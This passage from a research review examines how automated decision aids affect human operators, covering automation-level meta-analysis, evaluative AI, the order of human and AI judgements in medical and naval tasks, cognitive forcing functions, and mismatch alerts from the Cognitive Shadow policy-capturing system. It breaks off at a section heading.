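The individual experiments are small, and most vary several things at once. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis to look for a general pattern. They ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation. A design ranks higher if it takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage, so a recommendation ranks above informational support.

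They then correlated these ranks with the results using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
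| Performance on the main task after the automation stops | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was thus associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The correlations for workload and situation awareness were weaker, and results varied between experiments. Operators' workload rose with automation in two experiments, and situation awareness improved in two.

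The most relevant result comes from six experiments that spanned the boundary between information analysis and action selection. They include the three direct comparisons with air-defence operators, pilots and command-and-control participants described above. The average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues took this as a sign that operators become much more vulnerable once the automation chooses for them. They advised that operators keep some role in selecting decisions and actions if a breakdown is a serious concern.

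The figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure how operators performed after the automation had stopped. The correlations in those two were −0.82 and −1. None of the three direct comparisons contributed to the figure.

An operator whose classifier stops working knows to take over, but gets no such warning when it wrongly labels a fishing boat "hostile". The meta-analysis separated these cases, counting errors after wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, where the correlation was only −0.29. In one of the two experiments behind the −0.90, the most automated aid did leave people less able to resume the work themselves, but their tendency to accept the aid's output without enough checking did not depend on how much it automated. This finding is a problem for the view that informational support cures over-reliance.

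Onnasch and colleagues lacked the data to calculate effect sizes for most experiments, so they recorded only whether designs differed significantly. A small experiment that missed a real difference therefore counted as a tie. Many experiments also included a condition without automation, so some of the correlation for routine performance reflects the benefit of having any aid at all. The meta-analysis shows which way performance tends to go, but it can't be used to calculate how much performance a particular ship would lose by showing its crew a recommendation.

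Other critics doubt that such results apply to complex work. Kaber objected that individual experiments show inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they consider complex systems essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles from studies of complex work settings. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. The pattern did not seem to depend on expertise, but three experiments are too few to settle that.

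Wickens (2017), one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, defended the trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, and argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The two positions are easier to reconcile in practice than in principle, because a designer can treat the trade-off as a reason to test what happens when the aid fails without relying on experiments with students to predict the result.

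### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

The older experiments usually compared giving operators a conclusion with giving them a set of facts. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed evaluative AI, a move from recommendation-driven to hypothesis-driven decision support. In recommendation-driven support, the system gives an answer and often explains why it is correct. In hypothesis-driven support, the operator considers several possible answers, and the system supplies evidence for and against each.

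The reason for the change is that explaining an answer keeps the operator's attention on it. If the naval automation labels a contact "hostile" and lists three reasons, the operator learns little about how well "fishing boat" fits the contact's track. With evaluative AI, the operator can ask about the fishing boat hypothesis first. The display might show that the contact's position supports this hypothesis while its two turns count against it. The operator can then ask for the same evidence about an attacker and compare the two.

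A statistical quantity called the weight of evidence is one way to build such a display. For a cue e and the hypothesis that a contact is hostile, it is

W = log₂[P(e | hostile) / P(e | harmless)].

A positive weight favours "hostile" and a negative one favours "harmless". If attackers turn to follow the warship four times as often as harmless boats do, that cue has a weight of +2. If attackers also approach directly twice as often, that cue adds +1. If harmless contacts are eight times as likely as attackers to be near the fishing ground, being there has a weight of −3. If the cues are independent within each class, the weights can be added, and here they sum to 0. The evidence is balanced, so the odds that the contact is hostile are the same as before anyone looked at it. If attacks are rare, those odds strongly favour a fishing boat.

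The example also shows how small the difference between information and an answer can be. A display that adds up the three weights and includes the initial odds produces a classification. Leaving out the sum gives the operator more work and more chances to make a mistake. If the turns and the direct approach are two signs of the same manoeuvre, the operator may count the same evidence twice, as the automation might.

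*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which combines the weight of evidence with concepts that people can recognise in an image. In a web demonstration with skin-cancer images, users can examine the evidence for and against different diagnoses. The paper presents this design as a remedy for both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it. An experiment is needed to establish whether doctors make better diagnoses with the tool, since a demonstration can show only that the software produces such evidence.

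Miller did not propose abandoning recommendations everywhere. For example, they may remain the best way to improve decisions made at scale. He also did not reject existing methods for explaining AI, many of which can supply the evidence his design needs.

### Do people use the evidence?

Early tests have been disappointing. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that the design did not improve participants' decisions and that they engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. All the AI systems in the experiment still influenced how people decided, possibly because people left some of the thinking to the AI. The paper also cites Spatola (2024), who found that explanatory guidance from a chatbot did not improve results and that users often cared most about efficiency.

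This weakens one of the main arguments for informational support. Withholding an answer does not force operators to examine the case. An operator in a hurry can count the cues on each side, or read the first one and stop. Operators who do this lose the automation's weighing of the cues without gaining much understanding. A null result in one experiment does not rule out benefits for experts who have time and something at stake, but those who promise such benefits need to provide evidence for them.

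A larger experiment separated two effects that accuracy alone can hide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports on 290 people in the United Kingdom, out of 320 whom the researchers recruited online. Participants judged whether a text contained a particular theme and identified the words that supported their answer. They practised with feedback and then continued without it. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of five conditions:

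- no AI assistance
- a yes/no recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty
- a recommendation with the option of exploring other interpretations
- evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation

All five designs used the same task, so the comparison was cleaner than in many of the older experiments. The two intermediate designs are also relevant to real workplaces, which can give operators both an answer and the means to question it.

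The researchers measured sensitivity and the criterion separately. They calculated the criterion as c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts each rate into standard deviations on the bell curve. A c of 0 means no bias, a negative value means a person is readier to say "target", and a positive value means the person needs more evidence to say it. The main result, as the title indicates, was that performance was similar but bias differed.

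A difference in response bias (c) can matter a great deal on a ship, even when sensitivity (d′) is the same. Suppose operators have a d′ of 2 with either of two displays, but a c of −0.5 with the first and +0.5 with the second. If half of all contacts are hostile, operators classify 81% of contacts correctly with either display, but they miss more than four times as many hostile contacts with the second.

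The results for time are also mixed. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested support for pilots deciding whether and where to divert a flight. Thirty-two professional pilots worked through realistic scenarios that the researchers had checked with four other pilots. Some of the support gave recommendations. The alternative, continuous support, helps pilots reason forward as the situation develops instead of working backwards from a suggested airport.

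Continuous support encouraged pilots to think beyond the limits of the system. They also decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, so information need not slow people down, at least when an answer accompanies it. But combining the two could disrupt the pilots' forward reasoning.

Presenting evidence for and against without a recommendation is likely to demand more of the operator. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more cognitive effort and that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. It argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are medium or high, someone is accountable for the decision, and there is time to explore the options. A radiologist with a difficult scan may meet all these conditions, but a naval operator may not have enough time. An extra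 half-minute is manageable for a single ambiguous contact, but for forty contacts it comes to twenty minutes, during which some of them will have moved much closer.

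## Should operators judge before they see the automation's answer?

Operators can skim a list of evidence as easily as they can copy an answer. Another way to make them examine a contact is to ask for their own classification before showing the automation's, as comparative classification does. Studies of radiologists, physicians and online volunteers have compared this order with showing the automation's recommendation first. Some found that people decide better when they answer first, some found the reverse, and several found hardly any difference in accuracy.

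### Anchoring on the automation or on oneself

People who see an answer early tend to adjust too little away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. An operator who sees "hostile" before studying the track starts from that label and may look mainly for signs that confirm it. *First Impressions* (2026) found such an effect among people who read user reviews and an AI summary before giving their opinion. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

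Answering first anchors operators to their own answer instead of the automation's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons people find it hard to reverse a decision, including the effort already spent and a preference for evidence that supports what they think. It also cites Kirkebøen and colleagues, who linked reversing a decision to greater regret, even when reversals improved the results. An operator who has entered "not hostile" may therefore dismiss a correct "hostile" label that would have persuaded them before they answered.

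Researchers often measure these two pulls with the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they keep their first answer and 1 if they adopt the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, the average on a normalised version of this measure was 0.51. In a separate statistical model, the experts' own first judgement had slightly more weight than the AI's advice. Time pressure increased the advice's influence.

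A person who estimates a number can move halfway towards the advice, but a naval operator must either keep "not hostile" or switch. What matters then is how often the operator switches when the automation is right and how often when it is wrong. In the earlier naval example, the operator alone is right on 77 of every 100 contacts. Of the 31 or so on which the two disagree, the automation is right on about 19 and the operator on about 12. If the operator switches on a share s of the 19 and a share t of the 12, the team's accuracy in per cent is

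77 + 19s − 12t.

The ideal operator in this example would switch in about 86% of the disagreements where the automation is right and 54% of those where it is wrong, and would be correct 87% of the time overall. An operator who switches in only one of every 20 disagreements, regardless of which answer is right, is about a third of a percentage point more accurate than when working alone.

### Veterinary radiologists and 33 findings

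Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-ray images of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their answers. They changed their minds roughly once in 20 times.

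Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately gave final answers that matched it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The difference is small because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%.

Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% cutoff gave a sharper test, because the AI's evidence is nearly the same at 58% confidence as at 62%, but only a finding at 62% gets a flag. Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Those who gave their own answer first reported 25% and 40%. The flag therefore seems to have had more influence on the radiologists who saw the output immediately, beyond the effect of the confidence figure shown with it.

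This influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues compared the groups on findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output immediately answered correctly 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who gave their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The standard errors on the last two figures are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

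Across all findings, radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the AI's output immediately and 90% accurate when they answered first. The experiment was too small to establish a difference of this size. The AI alone scored 94%, but only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%. Error rates are therefore more informative than accuracy. The group that saw the output immediately missed 16% of the findings that were present, and the group that answered first missed 17%. Their false alarm rates were 8% and 9%, respectively.

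Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output made 10,560 provisional judgements and changed 70 of them, which is 5% of the cases in which they disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the 70 revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. Many spent little time on the AI's output after answering.

The answer-first group was also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For findings that a radiologist reported but the AI had not flagged, the immediate group would have consulted a colleague 11% of the time and the answer-first group 6%. For findings critical to the animal's health, the figures were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the immediate group gave the AI's output more thought. Radiologists who had already answered may also have considered the question settled. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals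 could have had a large effect on these rates.

Answering twice did not take noticeably longer. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, although individuals varied from about one minute to more than six. But the answer-first group rated the AI's effect on their speed lower, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. They found its output useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Clinics may stop using a system that users find useless, even if it improves accuracy.

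The participants knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. They also worked without the patient's history or other views of the same animal, and the researchers had chosen extra images on which experts disagree. Such images make anchoring easier to detect but may exaggerate its effect on normal work.

### When answering first helps

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by Jiamin Yin and three colleagues, reports a much more favourable result from an experiment in which physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. They received AI advice together with the clinical information, after making an initial diagnosis, or not at all. Those who received it after their own diagnosis were the most accurate and the best calibrated, meaning that their confidence most closely matched their accuracy. Physicians without advice did worst.

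Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, even though self-anchoring should lead people to reject such advice. Yin and colleagues concluded from the physicians' spoken thoughts and other analyses that answering first made the physicians process the clinical information more thoroughly and engage more actively with the AI's reasoning.

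*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) supports part of this explanation. It examined 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians, who received both correct and incorrect AI advice. Physicians often made wrong diagnoses because they failed to monitor their own reasoning or assess the system's. Making a diagnosis before seeing the advice gives them something definite to check it against. But thinking aloud can itself make people more reflective, so a radiologist working through 33 findings in silence may behave differently.

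Volunteers have also judged more accurately when they gave their own answer before seeing wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony. In the first of two experiments, 150 participants from Spain each judged three cases. A supposed AI system rated guilt correctly in the first two cases and incorrectly in the third. Across both experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before giving their own judgement.

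Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. This suggests anchoring but does not prove it, because many false alarms are normal when an event is uncommon, and officials may reach the same view independently.

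The results on criminal risk assessment are mixed. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Agudo and colleagues report that accuracy in that study was highest when people made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato and colleagues describe this gain as marginal. An earlier experiment by Fogliato and other collaborators detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance depending on whether people predicted first.

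The usual research methods may also give a lopsided picture. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 20 studies, or 90% of those reviewed, mainly asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, which lets researchers count how often people switch. But Agudo and colleagues report that public-sector systems typically show their assessment first. Much of the research on reliance therefore concerns people who have already committed to an answer, unlike many officials at work.

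### When a contradiction threatens an expert

Senior experts may also resist late advice because their standing rests on making sound decisions alone, and a contradiction from a machine can call that standing into question. Researchers call this identity threat. Advice that arrives with the case is less likely to provoke it, because the expert has not yet given an answer for the advice to contradict.

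*The Devil's Advocate* tested this idea in a randomised crossover experiment. Thirty experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) each diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos under two conditions. They saw the AI's advice with the video in one condition, and after making their own decision in the other.

Answering first helped the physiatrists reflect and improve on cases of medium difficulty. On difficult cases it could worsen their performance, which the paper attributes to resistance based on professional identity. Immediate advice reduced this resistance but risked automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice, on simpler tasks.

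The crossover design is an advantage because it compares each physiatrist with themselves. The identity explanation is harder to establish. An expert who works hard on a difficult video may stick to the first answer because of that effort, or because neither the video nor the advice settles the matter. The veterinary radiologists' behaviour also fits poorly with the idea that difficulty makes experts resist advice. They seldom revised their answers, and Fogliato and colleagues did not detect a link between willingness to revise and the difficulty of the finding. A stronger test of identity threat would compare how experts respond to advice that contradicts their own answer with how they respond to the same advice when it contradicts a colleague's.

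### Clinicians and a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the order of judgements with a large language model, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Eric Horvitz, who also worked on the veterinary study, was one of the researchers. Seventy clinicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The model analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's, and pointed out where the two disagreed.

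Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75%, and the model alone averaged 87%. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps in care, however, seeing the analysis first gave a significant advantage of 8.9 points.

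Everett and colleagues compared clinicians' scores before and after they saw the model's analysis, but did not separate the cases where its advice was right from those where it was wrong. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so seeing the advice late still changed many answers, mostly for the better. These clinicians revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did, perhaps because a written critique is harder to ignore than a red triangle beside a finding.

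In the experiment, the model also anchored on the clinicians' answers. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them beforehand, but only 3% of the time when the model answered first. The clinician's answer sometimes influenced the model despite instructions to disregard it.

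A model that sees the clinician's answer before finishing its analysis is more likely to share the clinician's errors, which undermines the reason for having a second opinion. The late-advice group may have done slightly worse partly because its advice was less independent. The software could avoid this by completing the model's analysis before giving it the clinician's answer. A naval classifier that processes only radar data would not have this problem.

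Clinicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging, in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, also reports that reading chest scans takes less time when the computer's marks appear from the start, though performance is slightly worse. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists recognised the danger of anchoring but worried about how much time the proposed remedies would add to a procedure, and they disagreed about whether the remedies would make diagnoses more accurate.

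### Making people stop and think

Asking for a first answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision so that people examine the case. Doctors already use others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. In the first, participants answered before seeing it and could then update their answer. In the second, they saw it only if they clicked a button. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

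The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, participants who had immediately seen its suggestion and explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Participants using the forcing designs found it 27% of the time, and those without AI found it 49% of the time. The forcing designs reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%.

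Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient was nearly the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. If forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, and the reported averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people more resistant to the AI in general, and only partly better at recognising its mistakes.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. A pause may therefore provide much of the benefit of a recorded first answer, without giving people an answer to defend. A pause is also easier to add to an existing display. But Buçinca and colleagues did not design the experiment mainly to compare the three designs, so it could have missed a real difference.

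The benefit also depended on how much people enjoyed mental effort, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy after wrong suggestions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Both groups improved at finding the ingredient itself. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

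### Advice to a group

A warship's crew often has to agree on what a contact is, and the timing of advice can affect their discussion. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments with teams making predictions. In the first, teams made better decisions when an algorithm advised them earlier, because they adopted its advice more readily. But they put less effort into joint sense-making, that is, working out together what the problem involves and how the available facts relate to the outcome.

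The second experiment also varied the quality of the algorithm. When it was poor, teams that received its advice early relied on it more, reasoned less on their own, and performed worse. Late advice preserved more of the shared understanding that a team needs to notice bad advice. That understanding may also help the team with its next contact, although a single session can't show how expertise develops over months.

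*It Depends on the Timing*, another team experiment, found an advantage for early help without the same loss. A chatbot gave teams information they needed to design a new product, and teams that received it in the first half of their discussion made better decisions than those that received it in the second half. The chatbot contributed facts, so its help was closer to informational support than to a recommendation. A designer could therefore show cues early, so that the team has more to reason with, and show the automation's classification later, so that the team has more reason to think.

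### Can accuracy, expertise or the task explain the conflict?

The table groups the results by whether the advice was good or bad. "Advice first" means people saw the automation's answer before giving their own.

| Experiment | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Advice first better, 96% to 94% | Answering first better, 66% to 62% | 91% with advice first and 90% with answering first |
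| Yin and colleagues | Answering first brought more benefit from good advice that contradicted the physician | Answering first made it easier to tell bad advice from good | Answering first better |
| Buçinca and colleagues (all forcing designs) | Immediate advice better, by about 5 points | Forcing better, 27% to 8% | No significant difference |
| Everett and colleagues | Not separated | Not separated | No significant difference, but advice first better on diagnosis and next steps |
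| *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* | Early advice better overall in the first experiment | Early advice harmful when the algorithm was poor | Depends on the algorithm |

The accuracy of the advice explains much of the difference between these results. Seeing the advice first helps when its accuracy exceeds L/(G + L), the threshold from the comparison between answers and information, where G is now the gain from seeing correct advice first and L is the loss from seeing wrong advice first. For the veterinary findings with the most certain answers, G is 2 points and L is 4, so the threshold is 67%. The AI was right on 94% of findings overall, which is consistent with the slight advantage for seeing its output immediately. For the meals, G is about 5 and L is 19, so the threshold is about 79%. The simulated AI's accuracy was slightly below that, and with a more accurate AI, seeing the advice first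 might have been better.

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* also fits this account. Participants watched contestants talk in a television game show and predicted whether the contestants would cooperate. Algorithms predicted this significantly better than people did, yet participants relied less on an algorithm's flags when they saw them after the video. Because the algorithms were more accurate, self-anchoring was the greater danger.

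Yin and colleagues' result fits this explanation less well. Their physicians gained more from correct contradicting advice when they had answered first, which makes G negative for those cases, so no level of accuracy would favour showing such advice earlier. Accuracy can explain which order works better only when answering first makes people less receptive to advice in general, and these physicians seem instead to have become better at telling good advice from bad.

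Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak spots in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. These results suggest that novices have more to gain from answering before they see a fallible aid, though each level of experience had only three readers.

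Experts can also be willing to overrule a machine that answers first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (81% versus 85%), because the AI raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold. The readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

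But expertise does not explain the conflict between the main experiments. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and still followed the flags. The physiatrists were also experienced, and which order suited them depended on the case. In Everett and colleagues' trial, years of experience made no significant difference.

The task probably matters more, although the results do not agree on how. A veterinary radiologist made 1,320 judgements, and reopening even a few on every image would have been tedious. Yin and colleagues' physicians could concentrate on one diagnosis and the reasons for it. This could explain why the radiologists hardly looked at late advice while the physicians examined it closely. Task difficulty is a less satisfactory explanation, because immediate advice most influenced the veterinary radiologists on findings that were hard to interpret, whereas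 the physiatrists risked accepting wrong advice on simpler tasks.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the order, the accuracy of the advice and the difficulty of the cases within one task. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) proposes part of this experiment with an aviation-inspired forecasting task. The design crosses the order of judgements with warnings about the AI's accuracy and follows people over repeated decisions. Repetition matters for naval work because operators who have seen the automation correct several mistakes may become more willing to switch to its answer, while those who have seen it give false alarms may stop looking at it.

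## Should the automation speak only when it disagrees?

An operator who answers first and then repeatedly sees the automation agree has little reason to keep reading its output. A mismatch alert shows the automation's classification only when it differs from the operator's. In the naval example, the classification would appear for about 31 of every 100 contacts instead of all 100.

If the automation reports only disagreements, no information is lost in principle, because an unchanged screen implies agreement. The hope is that operators will pay more attention to messages, since each one gives them a reason to look again. The risk is that when the operator and the automation misclassify a contact in the same way, nothing prompts a second look.

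### How Cognitive Shadow learns from an operator

The company Thales developed Cognitive Shadow, a prototype built around mismatch alerts, in Canada. Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury (2013), in *Cognitive shadow*, describe its use for classifying threats at sea. Cognitive Shadow learns from the operator's decisions, whereas the classifier in the naval example learned from contacts whose identities were known. Its method is called policy capturing, and the "policy" is the rule, often unspoken, that a person uses to turn cues into a decision.

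A task from Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, makes the method easy to follow. Participants classified vessels by counting warning signs among seven features, one of which was whether the vessel's identification signal was on. Up to two signs meant "friendly", three or four meant "uncertain", and five or more meant "suspect". Cognitive Shadow would handle such a task in five steps:

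1. It records the seven features of each vessel together with the class that the operator enters.
2. It fits a model that reproduces the operator's classes from the features. The 2013 version used a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the features.
3. When a new vessel appears, the model predicts which class this operator would normally give it.
4. Once the operator has entered a class, the software compares it with the prediction.
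5. If the two differ, the software warns the operator, who can keep or change the entry. The software goes on updating the model as decisions accumulate.

The second step needs enough decisions to learn from. In *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions*, Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues tried it with four experienced pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots decided whether to land or abort when an approach was unstable, meaning the aircraft was well off its proper path or speed. The researchers fitted seven kinds of model to 63 decisions from all four pilots. The best model was 99.8% accurate on decisions left out of its training.

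That figure is probably too high. The researchers also used the left-out decisions to tune the models, and they had asked the pilots to fly each approach towards a chosen outcome, which may have made the two decisions easier to tell apart. The experiment showed that software can collect and model decisions from a live simulation, but it did not test whether alerts help pilots. The team has since added a display of the features that most influenced the model's prediction, so that a pilot who receives a warning can check something specific.

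### Why a copy can beat the original

A model of an operator can correct that operator because people do not follow their own rules perfectly. Suppose an operator's rule gives the right class for 90 of every 100 contacts, but tiredness or distraction makes the operator depart from it at random on one contact in ten. The operator is then right 82 times, 81 by following the rule when it is correct and once by departing from it when it is wrong.

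A model that has captured the rule exactly is right 90 times. It triggers ten alerts, one each time the operator departs from the rule. Nine flag real slips, and the tenth flags an answer that was right by luck. An operator who accepted all ten alerts would also be right 90 times.

Psychologists call the replacement of a judge by a model of that judge "bootstrapping". They analyse it with the lens model, which treats a judgement as a weighted combination of cues:

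ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Here ra is the correlation between a person's judgements and the truth. Re measures how well the cues predict the truth when they have the best weights, and G measures how closely the person's weights match the best ones. Rs measures how consistently the person applies their own weights. C stands for anything useful that the person notices but a simple weighting of the cues leaves out.

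*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* defines the model of a judge as having the same G and Re as the person but perfect consistency (Rs = 1). The second term then disappears, so the model's accuracy is G·Re. If G is 0.9, Re is 0.8, the person's Rs is 0.75 and C is 0, the person's judgements correlate 0.54 with the truth and the model's correlate 0.72. The person would need a C above about 0.45 to do better than the model, which would mean noticing a lot that the cues do not cover.

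*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined the results of lens model studies and found that linear bootstrapping models were more successful than the human judges. The models' advantage was larger where researchers could score the decisions against an objective criterion.

### Errors that the model copies

Perfect consistency does not improve G. If the person in the example weighed the cues badly and had a G of 0.5, the model's correlation with the truth would be 0.40 instead of 0.72. The operator with the 90% rule makes nine errors in every 100 contacts by following that rule every time. The model makes the same nine errors, so none of them triggers an alert.

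The results of Schulze and colleagues suggest how such an error could enter a model. Their participants worked without automation because the experiment was a baseline for later tests of Cognitive Shadow. The researchers excluded four people as outliers, and the remaining 35 classified an average of 80.8% of vessels correctly. They tended to err toward the less threatening label, calling suspect vessels uncertain and uncertain vessels friendly. In the scenario with the lowest accuracy, they recognised only about 60% of the suspect vessels.

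Suppose a participant misremembered the rule and called a vessel suspect only if it showed six warning signs. A model of this person would learn the same faulty rule. When a vessel with five signs appeared, both would class it as uncertain and the screen would stay unchanged. If the person happened to call it suspect, the model would warn against the right answer. A personal model could therefore correct carelessness but not a faulty rule, and group averages can't show how many participants had a faulty rule and how many were just careless.

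A designer could train the model on the vessels' true classes, which are easy to obtain in a simulation but scarce at sea. The designer could also train it on the decisions of several good operators, which would filter out one person's odd habits but keep any mistake that the whole group makes. The choice changes what an alert means. An alert from a personal model means that the operator's decision differs from their usual ones, and the operator may have a good reason for that, such as a radio message not included in the model's input.

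### Alerts compared with recommendations

Cognitive Shadow can also display its prediction before the operator decides, so the same software can be used to compare two designs. Lafond, Labonté and colleagues (2020) compared them in *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System*, using a simulation in which participants judged how threatening aircraft were. Participants worked without support, in a recommendation mode that showed them the model's prediction first, or in a "shadowing" mode that notified them only when their decision differed from the model's.

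The recommendation mode gave no advantage over working without support, while the shadowing mode made both the participants and the model more accurate. Participants kept the benefit when the researchers removed the tool without warning. Neither mode affected workload. Participants initially trusted the system less in the shadowing mode, but this difference soon faded.

The model may have improved because of how it learns. In the recommendation mode, participants see the prediction before they decide, so some of the decisions the software records partly copy its own output. If the model starts with a mistake and participants accept it, the next round of training reinforces the mistake. In the shadowing mode, participants give their first answer before seeing the prediction for that aircraft. More consistent participants are also easier to model, so each improvement could have contributed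 to the other.

The benefit continued after participants stopped using the tool, which suggests that they learned something from the alerts, perhaps by noticing when they had drifted from their own rule. Initial trust was probably lower because people using a system that alerts them only to disagreements don't see the cases where it agrees with them. They may think its judgments are poor until some of the alerts turn out to be justified.

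The experiment favours the mismatch alert, but it can't establish that showing only mismatches caused the benefit. In the shadowing mode, unlike the recommendation mode, participants answered first and were then alerted only if the software's prediction differed from their answer. Answering first can itself improve decisions, although people may anchor on their own answers. A third mode, in which participants answered first and always saw the prediction, would separate the two effects.

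The result may not apply to an ordinary classifier. A model of the operator adds no independent evidence, and its recommendations mostly match what people were about to do anyway. That could explain why the recommendation mode did not help here, whereas Bartlett and McCarley's participants improved with recommendations from an aid that had its own evidence about each image.

The next two phases that Schulze and colleagues plan will not settle this question, because neither tests a mismatch alert. Cognitive Shadow will first show a recommendation when the participant selects a vessel, and in the following phase it will add a confidence value.

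### When people give in to a model of themselves

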